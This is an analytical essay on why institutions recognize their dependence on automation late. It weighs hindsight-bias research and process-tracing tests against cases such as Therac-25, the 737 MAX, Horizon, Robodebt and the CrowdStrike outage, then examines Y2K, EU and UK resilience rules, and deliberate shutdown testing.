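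A rough interval for when an office came to depend on its software would often have been enough to reveal a long delay in recognizing that dependence, though not always a short one. One manager might say the office depends on the software when clerks check half the claims, on day 500, and another when they check one in ten, on day 900. If the office recognizes its dependence only after a scandal on day 2,000, the delay is between 1,100 and 1,500 days, and both managers would agree that recognition came late. If the scandal comes on day 600, they would disagree about whether it was late.

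The ends of the interval are arguably vague too, since there is no sharp boundary between clear and borderline cases. This is a problem for theories of vagueness, but people can still choose a line, just as a speed limit need not match a natural boundary between safe and dangerous driving.

Measurement is the harder practical problem. Police can measure speed, but an office can usually count only how many claims its clerks check. If the clerks check half the claims but catch only half the errors in them, *q* is 0.75, the same as if they checked a quarter of the claims perfectly. A manager who counted only checks would think the first arrangement was twice as good. The FAA lacked even a basic count for manual flying.

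The argument also requires a series of small steps, and neither the design of the Therac-25 nor the repeal of section 69 involved one.

### What people think they would have known

Even where a transfer had a date, people may only think it was noticeable because they know that it ended badly. The skeptic's second argument begins with this possibility:

1. People who know that a system failed overestimate how likely the failure looked beforehand.
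2. They also judge a decision more harshly than they would if it had turned out well.
3. Almost everyone who says that an institution should have recognized a transfer earlier knows that a failure followed.
4. Inquiries study the systems that failed and leave out similar ones that did not.
5. Therefore their findings cannot show that the transfer was easy to recognize, or that failing to mark it caused the harm.

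The classic evidence for the first premise is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 article. In the first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only this passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the real one, a different outcome for each group, so three of these groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated, from the passage, how probable each outcome had been.

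In one version, students who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory an average probability of 34 percent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events, and in every one, learning an outcome made it seem more probable, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. An investigator who searches an archive after an accident may select documents in the same way. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of Pearl Harbor, who wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

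In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome but tried to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, which was not significantly better. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students had answered. Those who knew an outcome gave it a probability 8.7 points higher than those who did not. This experiment is the closest to an inquiry, which has to reconstruct what other people could have seen.

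Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) found the effect among 890 people, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias*, a preprint, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37. That interval is oddly lopsided, so one of these figures may be a misprint. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online record of replications, lists another failure from 2024, but its description is similar enough to the Brazilian study's that both may use the same data.

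The first premise rests on more than this one experiment. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, reports that researchers have found the bias in many experimental and real settings. The replications make its size harder to predict, so nobody can correct an inquiry's findings by subtracting 10 points. Fischhoff reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, so an investigator who promises to avoid hindsight may be just as prone to it.

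### Good decisions that turn out badly

Hindsight bias affects how probable a failure seems. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people also judge a decision by its result when they know the odds. Twenty students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life expectancy but had an 8 percent death rate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

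Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcomes, students rated the successful decision higher in 44 percent of comparisons and lower in 9 percent. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings also favored successful decisions.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating from memory. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these people thought the outcome should count. This is strong evidence of outcome bias in one medical scenario, but it doesn't show how large the bias would be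 for engineers or regulators.

Judgments of the FAA's directive after the first 737 MAX crash are open to this kind of bias. If Boeing had corrected MCAS before another sensor failed, people might now describe the decision to keep the aircraft flying as a measured response, even though the FAA would have known no more in November 2018 than it actually did.

A bad outcome can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey note that when we don't know what information a decision-maker had, a disaster gives us some reason to suspect a bad decision. People can also learn from outcomes. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß and others in which hindsight bias accompanied better estimates for new cases. After the Therac-25 accidents, engineers were right to put less trust in software without hardware backups, but we shouldn't assume that AECL had the same evidence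 in 1983.

### The cells that inquiries leave empty

The fourth premise is Charles Perrow's point about accident investigations, and it would be a problem even for an investigator with no hindsight bias at all. Inquiries fill only one column of this table:

| | Failed | Did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked transfer | Inquiries find these, as with the Therac-25, the 737 MAX and Horizon | Almost nobody looks for these |
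| Marked transfer | Inquiries would find these as well | Institutions may have records, but nobody has counted them |

To find out whether unmarked transfers fail more often, we would need both columns. Suppose inquiries in each of two industries examine ten failures, and find that nine involved unmarked transfers. With invented totals, the industries could still be very different:

| | Industry A | Industry B |
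|---|---|---|
| Unmarked transfers | 900, of which 9 failed (1%) | 100, of which 9 failed (9%) |
| Marked transfers | 100, of which 1 failed (1%) | 900, of which 1 failed (about 0.1%) |

In industry A, most transfers go unmarked, and marking them makes no difference to how often they fail. In industry B, most transfers are marked, and the unmarked ones fail 81 times as often as the marked ones. Someone who read only the accident reports could not tell the industries apart, because most of the failed transfers in both were unmarked.

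The ratio of failures after unmarked transfers to failures after marked ones equals the ratio of unmarked to marked transfers, multiplied by the ratio of their failure rates. The product is 9 in both industries, from 9 × 1 in industry A and 1/9 × 81 in industry B. Inquiries reveal only the product. If nearly all failures involve unmarked transfers, marking is rare, or marked transfers fail less often, or both. This inference assumes the inquiries are a fair sample of failures, but well-known cases may be well known partly because the failure surprised the institution.

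Even complete figures would not prove that marking the transfer prevents failures. A careful organization might both record its dependence on automation and train its staff to manage without it, and the training could explain its better results. Researchers would have to compare organizations that had similar fallbacks but differed in whether they had recorded their dependence.

### Evidence from before the failure

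Documents written before a failure partly answer the hindsight argument, because knowledge of the failure could not have influenced them. Bruce Jacobs described the danger of portfolio insurance in 1983, and Boeing's authorized representative asked about a single failed sensor in 2015. Reading such documents directly is safer than relying on later accounts, because *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight bias, found that authors pass their bias into what they write and can increase it in their readers.

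These documents show that somebody could see the danger at the time, but not that the warning stood out. An executive who received Jacobs's memorandum may have received many others about dangers that never materialized. To judge how much attention Jacobs's warning deserved, we would need to know how often similar warnings proved wrong, but investigators rarely collect warnings about systems that kept working.

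Hindsight is also less likely to distort a judgment that something is "load-bearing", because the definition does not require predicting a failure. An AECL engineer who believed that the software would fail once in a billion treatments could still have written down that nothing else would stop the beam if it did. That depended on the machine's design, which was the same before and after the accidents. Hindsight is more of a problem when the fallback is a person. Other crews had coped, but after Air France 447 it is easy to think that no crew would have.

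Some transfers had a date, and people and institutions identified some dependences before any harm occurred, so the skeptic is wrong that there was never anything to mark. But nobody knows how many transfers to automation have gone unrecorded and done no harm, so the share that end in failure is also unknown.

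## Testing the explanations against the same cases

Researchers can test the explanations for late recognition against documented cases, because the explanations predict different things about what the records should contain. They can't test them statistically, because nobody has counted the transfers that went unrecorded and did no harm. So far, researchers have mostly applied each explanation to the case that suits it best. A fairer test applies all of them to every case, and then to another case that none of them was developed to explain.

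### How process tracing works

Political scientists call this kind of test process tracing. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) describes it as a systematic examination of evidence chosen because it bears on particular hypotheses. The reasoning is much like a detective's, and Collier teaches it partly through a Sherlock Holmes story.

A *hoop test* looks for evidence that must exist if a theory is true. A murder suspect must have been near the victim, so one who was in another city is innocent, but being nearby does not prove guilt. A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the theory were false. A suspect caught holding the murder weapon is probably guilty, but one without it may still be guilty, because many murderers get rid of the weapon. Collier also describes weak clues, which he calls straws in the wind, and "doubly decisive" evidence, which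 confirms one theory and eliminates its rivals. He cautions that social scientists often find it hard to eliminate a theory for good.

Bayes' theorem shows how differently the two main tests work. In this example, a researcher starts out 50 percent confident in a theory, and the chances of finding the evidence are invented:

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence after finding it | Confidence after not finding it |
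|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

Failing a hoop test nearly rules a theory out, but passing one adds little to the researcher's confidence in it. Finding smoking-gun evidence nearly confirms a theory, but not finding it changes little. Real evidence falls between these types, and a 2019 addendum to Collier's article recommends newer methods that treat the strength of a test as a matter of degree.

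### What each explanation predicts

If control passed to automation by drift, the record should not contain a single decision that transferred most of it. This is a hoop test. Strategic ignorance usually implies that such a decision exists, because people avoiding liability for an earlier action must have taken one. Skeptics who think the transfer happened at no definite point also expect to find no date for it, so the same evidence tests their view.

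If normalization of deviance explains a case, the record should show a warning, a formal review, and a decision to accept the risk. Drift implies that people missed or misread the warning, and strategic ignorance implies that they kept it out of the review. A signed review that accepts the danger would be nearly conclusive evidence for normalization. In an organization that routinely records its reviews, the absence of such a review would count heavily against it.

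According to the diffusion explanation, different people each knew part of the danger, and nobody had a duty to put the parts together. Finding one person who understood the whole danger and had a duty to report it would be strong evidence against diffusion. If strategic ignorance is the explanation, we would expect that such a person existed, or that someone with that duty deliberately avoided finding out.

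The invisibility explanation predicts that people had no usable signal before the failure. Normalization requires a signal, since reviewers can't accept a warning that nobody received. Invisibility also predicts that people discover noisy faults sooner than silent ones, but this is only a hoop test because almost anyone would expect it.

Finally, if people knew of the danger but set that knowledge aside, there should be documents showing that those responsible knew, ideally with their reasons for not acting. Finding such a document would strongly support this explanation, but how much its absence counts against the explanation depends on who searched. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* for education researchers borrows an example from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel, in which someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has good evidence that the pocket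 holds no change. Finding no document in an archive is weaker evidence if only the institution itself can search it.

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out Alaska Airlines 261 and Challenger because neither accident involved a transfer of control to automation. The last column gives the recognition lag where the evidence allows an estimate.

| Case | What moved to software | Datable step? | Who knew at least part of it | Who had a duty to report | Signals | Recognition lag |
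|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Safety checks, from hardware | Yes, a design decision by 1982 | A clinic's consultant, Canadian regulators, some hospital physicists | The manufacturer | Burns, error messages, blown fuses on the older machine | About 4 years |
| Manual flying | Most control of the flight path, from pilots | No | The FAA, by 1996 | The FAA and airlines | Accidents and incident reports, but no count of manual flying | Unknown; 17 years from the FAA's 1996 report to the 2013 findings |
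| 737 MAX | Some control of the stabilizer, from pilots | Yes, March 30, 2016 | Several Boeing employees | Boeing and its authorized representatives | A slow response in a simulator, questions from staff | About 2 years in service |
| Market making | Quoting prices, from firms with obligations | No | The SEC, by January 2010 | Nobody for all markets together | Trading statistics, but no combined data | Unknown; recognition still incomplete in September 2010 |
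| Boston hospital alerts | Remembering some tests, from doctors | No, though the faults had dates | Nobody, as far as investigators found, for the missing alerts | Staff who changed the rules | Complaints about extra alerts | None, because nobody has shown that testing depended on the alerts |
| FirstEnergy | Noticing changes on the grid, from operators | Roughly, 1995 | Staff who had seen the alarms fail before | Nobody, because there was no procedure | Missing alarms, flat charts, telephone calls | About 9 years |
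| Horizon | Calculating what a branch owed, from subpostmasters | Yes, from 1999 | Fujitsu engineers, then Post Office managers and lawyers | The Post Office, as prosecutor | Unexplained shortfalls, calls to the helpline | About 20 years |
| Robodebt | Checking income discrepancies, from staff | Yes, 2016 | Government lawyers | Officials who prepared the Cabinet proposal | Complaints, tribunal decisions | A little over 3 years |

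Four of the transfers included a step that somebody could have recorded the day it happened, but recognition still took between two and about 20 years. In every case except the Boston hospital's, somebody knew part of the danger before the institution recognized it. So neither the lack of a clear date nor complete ignorance can be the general reason for late recognition. The table can't show what leads to prompt recognition, because all eight cases became known through a failure.

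### Where each explanation fails

The drift explanation does not fit Robodebt, where the government replaced staff checks with an automated system in a single program that it had costed in advance. It also does not fit the Therac-25 or Horizon. Treating such decisions as steps in an industry-wide drift changes what the theory claims. TASO's briefing, again following Bennett and Checkel, says that the more researchers modify a hypothesis to fit contrary evidence, the more they should look for new predictions to test. A theory of industry-wide drift would have to predict, for example, that other makers of radiation machines removed their hardware interlocks gradually over the same years.

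Normalization explains little about the market in 2010, because no panel had reviewed and accepted the risk that automated traders would all withdraw at once. It explains little about the Boston lead alert either, because there is no sign that anyone at the hospital noticed an anomaly to review in 850 days.

The Post Office is the hardest case to explain by diffused responsibility. Fujitsu held much of the technical knowledge, but the Post Office, as prosecutor, had a clear duty to investigate Horizon and disclose what it found. Its 2010 report arguing against an independent review considered both Horizon's reliability and the effect on prosecutions, so by then the main obstacle was not that different people held the relevant facts.

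Horizon is also a problem for the invisibility explanation. Subpostmasters complained from its early months, yet recognition took about 20 years, while the Boston hospital learned of its unwanted alerts almost immediately. Complaints speed up discovery only if they reach someone willing to believe them. The Boston complaints came from doctors, whom the hospital had no reason to distrust, and it could easily act on them. The Post Office suspected the people who complained and would have had to reopen convictions if they were right.

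Strategic ignorance does not explain the manual flying case. In 1996 the FAA studied weaknesses in its own field of responsibility instead of avoiding an inquiry, and the recorded reasons for its later slowness concern cost rather than liability.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security software company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company's Falcon sensor runs on customers' computers to detect attacks. Part of it works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor most activity and is harder for intruders to disable. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary application usually stops only that application.

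CrowdStrike sent its customers two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor contained program code. The company tried these first on its own computers and then with early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content consisted of settings that told the sensor which new kinds of attack to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) listed greater customer control over these settings only as a planned addition. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress in September 2024 that CrowdStrike released such updates 10 to 12 times a day and sent them to all customers at once (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

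CrowdStrike had a good reason for sending fast updates. Attackers change their methods quickly, and a customer who delays an update is less protected against the newest ones. But the arrangement also transferred control to CrowdStrike. A hospital's computer staff kept formal authority over its machines and could postpone a new version of the sensor, while an automated process at CrowdStrike changed the sensor's behavior several times a day. CrowdStrike relied mainly on a program called the Content Validator to catch mistakes in these changes.

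The fault entered the sensor on February 28, 2024, in version 7.11, which included a new template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. In the company's tests, the 21st field always contained a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The template passed a stress test on March 5, and four sets of settings that used it worked normally that spring.

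At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released two more sets. One required the sensor to compare the 21st value with something specific. The Content Validator also assumed that the sensor would have 21 values, so it approved the set. When the sensor looked for the 21st value, it read past the end of its list into other memory, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. At first, someone had to restart each one by hand and delete the faulty file. The company introduced automated repairs on July 22, and about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by July 29.

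### The effects on airlines, hospitals and banks

The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage affected a quarter of the Fortune 500 and caused $5.4 billion in losses. Airlines canceled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 others, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. The outage also disrupted emergency call centers.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on hospitals using scans that repeatedly checked whether their systems responded over the internet. The researchers had set up the scans earlier to monitor ransomware attacks. The scans detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with data. The researchers classified 239 of the 1,098 failed services they examined as directly relevant to patients, including fetal monitoring and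 systems for viewing medical images. Among the hospitals whose network outages they timed, 58 percent recovered within six hours and 8 percent took more than two days.

These disruptions coincided with the update, though the researchers did not confirm the cause at each hospital. Their count of failed connections to hospitals' electronic records rose from an average of 6 a day in the previous two weeks to 128 on July 19. The scans could not show whether staff had found another way to work or whether any patient was harmed.

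Banks had trouble processing transactions. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that the impact varied but consumers suffered minimal harm. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes insights on operational resilience after CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that firms that had mapped their important services and the resources behind them could decide what to restore first. FStech's *FCA tells financial firms to increase operational resilience after CrowdStrike chaos* adds that withdrawals from the Link cash machine network rose sharply that morning, so some people may have fallen back on cash.

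In the earlier notation, *q* therefore depended on what someone was trying to protect. It was almost 1 for an affected computer, because nobody could step in between the arrival of the settings and the crash. It was often much lower for a payment or a hospital appointment.

Recognition can reasonably be dated to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis of August 6, 2024. The company recorded that its validator had let the faulty settings through and that it should release every such update in stages, and it took responsibility for making the changes. Meyers testified that the validator had been in use for more than a decade. If safe updates had depended on it from the start, recognition took more than ten years, even though the fault itself was less than five months old.

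### How the predictions did

The invisibility explanation works best for the fault. The mismatch produced no symptom for 142 days, and CrowdStrike reversed the update within 78 minutes once computers began to crash. The four earlier successes were no evidence that the 21st field worked, because those settings would have run normally whether or not the sensor had a value to supply. Yet in its preliminary review, the company listed previous successful releases among its reasons for going ahead in July. A single test with a specific value in that field would have revealed the problem, so the fault was detectable before the crashes.

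The explanation fits the dependence itself less well, because the dependence was not hidden. CrowdStrike knew that it sent the settings to every customer at once, and it knew the value of releasing software in stages because it already released code that way. Meyers said that the company had not treated the settings as code because they were only configuration information, and that he did not believe treating them as code was standard in the industry even after the outage. Releasing the settings in stages would have limited the damage even if nobody had found the fault beforehand. If the first stage had reached 1 percent of the affected computers and the company had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

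Drift fits only part of this case. Each customer's computers came under the automated process when the customer installed the sensor, which happened on an easily identified day. The wider economy's dependence grew as one organization after another bought the same product, without anyone deciding that a quarter of the Fortune 500 should be exposed to one company's mistake. CrowdStrike's documents do not establish whether the company deliberately exempted the settings from staged release or never reconsidered an early habit.

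On the public evidence, normalization of deviance does not explain the CrowdStrike case. Meyers said that, to his knowledge, the problem had never occurred before, and there is no known review in which anyone accepted it. CrowdStrike was reassured by past success, but normalization of deviance requires people to examine a warning and approve it.

Diffused responsibility fits the security industry's part in the outage better than CrowdStrike's own. The two conflicting numbers were in different parts of the product, but one company was responsible for both. Across the industry, nobody had to pass on what others had learned. In 2007 a faulty update from another security company, Symantec, had crashed Windows computers. Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually, adding a way to restore a working system automatically, and moving code out of the kernel. Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's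 senior Democrat, wanted to know whether CrowdStrike had considered that case, but the hearing record contains no answer.

Public bodies also differed widely in how much they knew about such dependence. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* notes that problems with outside suppliers were the leading cause of the operational incidents firms reported between 2022 and 2023. The British regulator had this information before the outage because firms reported incidents to it. For American hospitals, Tully and colleagues knew of no organization that could monitor the availability of critical technology nationally in near-real time. This contrast supports the diffusion explanation, since people knew more where someone was responsible for collecting the facts.

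Nobody has produced a document showing that CrowdStrike's managers knew of the mismatch, so there is no conclusive evidence of strategic ignorance. In written questions after the hearing, the committee's chairman cited press reports that almost two dozen former employees accused the company of putting speed before quality. CrowdStrike denied that poor quality control had caused the outage. Asked how many internal complaints about quality control it had received in the past year, it answered that it considered "a range of feedback" and gave no number.

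### Which explanations compete

Zaks (2017) argues in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* that explanations in social science are very rarely mutually exclusive, so evidence for one need not count against another. That is largely true here, because the explanations often concern different stages of the same process.

Drift explains how control moves to automation gradually, so it competes with the explanation that control moves through a single decision. The evidence favors drift for manual flying and market making, and a single decision for the Therac-25, Horizon and Robodebt. The MAX combined a decision that can be dated with gradual changes to an old design.

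The other explanations concern what happens after control has moved. While the automation works, people may see no sign that they have lost their fallback. When a sign does appear, the people who see it may know only part of the danger or have no duty to report it. If it reaches a formal review, the reviewers may accept the risk in good faith. Later, when admitting the problem would mean paying compensation or reopening old cases, managers may avoid finding out more. An institution can go through several of these stages, but not necessarily all of them or in this order.

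At the Post Office, subpostmasters at first could not see the pattern in their shortfalls, and managers later avoided a review. The 2010 report is strong evidence of motive at that time, but it can't show what officials understood when they installed Horizon.

The explanations can conflict when applied to a particular person at a particular time. If an engineer didn't report a fault, the explanation depends on whether they had the information and whether they had a duty to report it. A manager who received a warning may have judged it on its merits or rejected it because of the consequences of accepting it. The manager's motive is the hardest of these to establish, but it matters most for deciding who deserves blame.

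### Records that would settle more

Several of the remaining disputes depend on evidence that someone could collect or release:

| Open question | Record that would help |
|---|---|
| Did CrowdStrike exempt its settings from staged release by decision or by habit? | The first release policy for those settings, and any later proposal to change it |
| Did its staff warn of such a failure? | Complaints about quality, and results of tests on earlier updates |
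| Did Boeing's reviewers knowingly accept reliance on one sensor? | Minutes and approvals for the redesign of March 2016 |
| Have pilots lost manual skills through disuse? | Hours flown by hand, with repeated tests of the same pilots |
| Did patients' tests depend on the Boston alerts? | Testing rates while the alerts worked and while they did not |
| When did Post Office managers stop honestly believing in Horizon? | Who received each warning, and what they wrote in reply |

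Some of these records may not exist, and their absence will mean different things in different cases. Congressional staff obtained many of Boeing's internal documents and found no formal review that accepted the single sensor, so there probably was none. CrowdStrike wrote both main technical accounts of its outage. It also hired two outside companies to review its code and processes, and their full findings could show whether anyone had warned about the settings before July 2024.

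## Attempts to mark a transfer before a failure

CrowdStrike and most of the other institutions studied so far learned how much depended on their automation after it had failed. Some institutions have tried to find out earlier by listing their systems, setting limits on disruption, or switching equipment off. We can judge these attempts by whether they measure how much work the automation does or what would happen if it stopped. A shop's till may do all the arithmetic, but the shop can stay open without it if the shopkeeper can add up a bill on paper. The amount of work shows how far control has passed to a machine, but only the effect of stopping it is evidence about *q*, the chance that nothing else prevents harm when the machine fails.

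### The year 2000 problem

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year. To find the age of someone born in 1935, such a program would calculate 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999, but 00 − 35 = −35 in 2000. Engineers had known of the fault for decades, and everybody knew when it would matter most, so an official who warned about it didn't have to persuade anyone that a failure might happen someday.

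To fix the fault, organizations first had to find out which programs they had. US federal agencies listed their systems, marked those they considered "mission-critical", and reported their progress on these to the White House budget office every quarter. By the end of 1999 they had marked about 6,000. An agency could repair, replace or retire a system, and then had to test the result.

A list of important systems does not show whether anyone could manage without them. In August 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, published guidance that came closer to addressing this. It advised agencies to start from their main functions, such as paying benefits, and work out how a computer failure would affect each one. It also advised them to decide the lowest acceptable level of service, plan how to provide it by other means, and test the plan. An agency that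 followed this advice would have recorded, before any failure, which systems it could not manage without.

No major service collapsed on January 1, 2000, but there were many smaller faults, and the US Defense Department could not process information from some spy satellites for several hours. One of the worse failures went unnoticed until May. Software at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and so gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

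The US Commerce Department estimated that the country would spend about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem, and people soon asked whether the money had been wasted. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of it had been. Countries that started late and spent little had few serious failures, as did the many American schools and small businesses that had done almost nothing. He thought organizations could have left many systems alone and fixed any that failed.

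Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had worked on the problem for the consultancy Deloitte, defended the effort in a 2017 lecture. He argued that engineers had found and corrected serious faults, so the danger was real. Countries that started late could benefit from work done elsewhere, he said, because manufacturers sold the same corrected products everywhere. Some of these countries also depended less on computers.

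The quiet New Year is consistent with both Thomas's view that the repairs worked and Quiggin's view that there was little to repair, so it can't settle the dispute by itself. Quiggin's comparisons are better evidence, but they mostly concern systems that people could do without for a few days. A school can repair its timetable program after it fails, but a bank that loses its ownership records may not have time for repairs. Waiting for a system to fail is reasonable only if something else can do its job in the meantime, and the 1998 guidance told agencies to find out whether anything could. Quiggin may therefore be right about much of the spending but wrong about the most important systems.

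The outcome also provides little evidence of whether the contingency plans would have worked. Repairing the programs lowered *p*, the chance of a dangerous output. Where a repair succeeded, staff never had to use the plan, so *q* remained unknown. The year 2000 problem does show that thousands of organizations could list what they depended on when they had a deadline, but most automation has no such deadline.

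### Rules that require firms to name what they depend on

Financial regulators now require firms to keep such lists permanently. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their information technology contracts. Each firm must also identify the functions whose disruption would seriously damage its finances or the continuity of its services.

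The EU's three financial supervisory authorities combined these registers to find suppliers that many firms shared. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they considered how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported firms' critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. They published their first list of critical suppliers on November 18, 2025. By July 2026 they had designated 19, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

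The EU's test covers more than the amount of work a supplier does, because it also considers how easily firms could replace the supplier, and so what would happen without it. But authorities make this judgment from documents, and a firm may have a second supplier under contract and still need a year to move its systems there. The authorities may also have limited power over companies based abroad. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported such doubts about cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, although the list included some of their EU subsidiaries.

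Since 2022, UK rules have required banks, insurers and other large financial firms to identify their important business services, such as making payments, and set an *impact tolerance* for each, meaning the most disruption they could accept before it caused customers intolerable harm. By March 2025 they had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible conditions.

Skeptics object that the definition of load-bearing automation depends on "the time available" and that nobody has said how long that is. An impact tolerance helps with this problem. Suppose a bank decides that customers can wait at most 24 hours for a payment. By the bank's own standard, its payment software is load-bearing if staff would need 36 hours to start processing payments some other way, but not if they could do it in 12. The 24-hour limit is a choice, but the bank has to make it in advance and can test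 itself against it.

A firm's options are limited if its supplier fails, and several firms may share a supplier. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* describes such a supplier as a possible single point of failure for many firms. Under a law passed in 2023, the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other regulators then oversee the services concerned. The Treasury makes every designation through published regulations, so each one has a dated public record (HM Treasury, 2024).

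The first four designations, all of cloud providers, took effect on July 13, 2026, as announced in HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported five more on November 17. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* describes these five as a broader mix, including suppliers of payments and investment technology. CrowdStrike is not among the nine.

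### What the British tests must show

The regulators' rules, including the Bank of England's (2024) version, require each designated supplier to document the people, technology and other companies behind its critical services, and how they depend on one another. The supplier must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption and test whether it could stay within that limit. It must also test and approve any change to a critical service before making it. The rules define disruption to include a service "not performing as intended", so they cover wrong outputs as well as outages.

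The Bank of England (2024) and the other regulators say in their guidance that the tests should "assume that disruption has occurred" and not dwell on how likely it is. In the notation used here, suppliers must set *p* aside and examine *q*. By contrast, AECL's 1983 analysis of the Therac-25 gave software errors tiny probabilities and did not cover what would stop the beam if one occurred. The regulators recommend repeating a test under worse conditions, for example at a busy time or during a public holiday or major upgrade. Suppliers must also tell regulators which scenarios they could not cope with, and should avoid an "excessive 'good news culture'" in their reports.

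The regulators don't accept certificates as a substitute. According to the guidance, a certificate may confirm that a supplier has a disaster recovery policy and tests it regularly, without showing whether the tests were rigorous or how the supplier would handle a particular failure.

Little of this testing was due by late 2026:

| Suppliers | Designated | First self-assessment due | First scenario tests and joint exercise with customers due |
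|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle | July 2026 | October 2026 | July 2027 |
| BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 | November 2026 | February 2027 | November 2027 |

The suppliers may have run their own tests, but the new rules had not yet required any results. So Britain has named these dependencies without yet knowing how well the financial system would manage if a supplier failed.

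The Treasury also designated the companies after some fairly clear warnings. In April 2015 a failure of Bloomberg's terminals led the British government's debt office to postpone a sale of short-term debt, more than 11 years before the Treasury designated the company. In October 2025 a fault in an automated system that Amazon used to manage internet addresses disrupted services around the world, including those of some British banks. Neither failure threatened the financial system, so the designations did come before the kind of disaster they are meant to prevent, but they are much weaker examples of recognition before any failure.

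Designation partly meets the definition of recognition used here, because a responsible institution has recorded the dependence and regulators can hold the supplier to its duties. But HM Treasury says that financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, so in a crisis the supplier, its customers and three regulators would all have some responsibility. The regime also covers only outside suppliers, so a bank that had come to depend critically on its own software would have to discover this through its impact tolerances.

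### Switching it off on purpose

Turning a system off is the most direct way to find out what would happen without it. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, gives an example involving Chubby, a service that helps the company's other programs coordinate, for instance by agreeing which copy of some data is the main one. The worldwide version of Chubby failed so rarely that engineers elsewhere in the company began to build programs that could not work without it, although its operators had never promised constant availability. Those programs then failed whenever Chubby did.

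The operators responded by making Chubby slightly less reliable. They had a target for how much of the time it should work, and if no real failure had brought it down to that target in a quarter, they shut it off for a while on purpose. Any team that had come to depend on it too heavily found out soon after making the mistake, while the operators were ready to turn it back on. These shutdowns address the problem that people learn almost nothing about a fallback from a long record without failures.

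Disconnecting a system can also reveal that several devices share one weakness. In 2008 the lighthouse authorities of Britain and Ireland jammed satellite navigation signals off the Yorkshire coast and sailed one of their own ships through the area. Alan Grant and colleagues reported the next year that the jamming affected both the ship's position on the chart and other equipment that relied on the same signal, including the transponder that tells nearby vessels where a ship is. Some receivers gave false positions rather than none. A captain who had counted these devices as separate safeguards would have overestimated the protection they gave.

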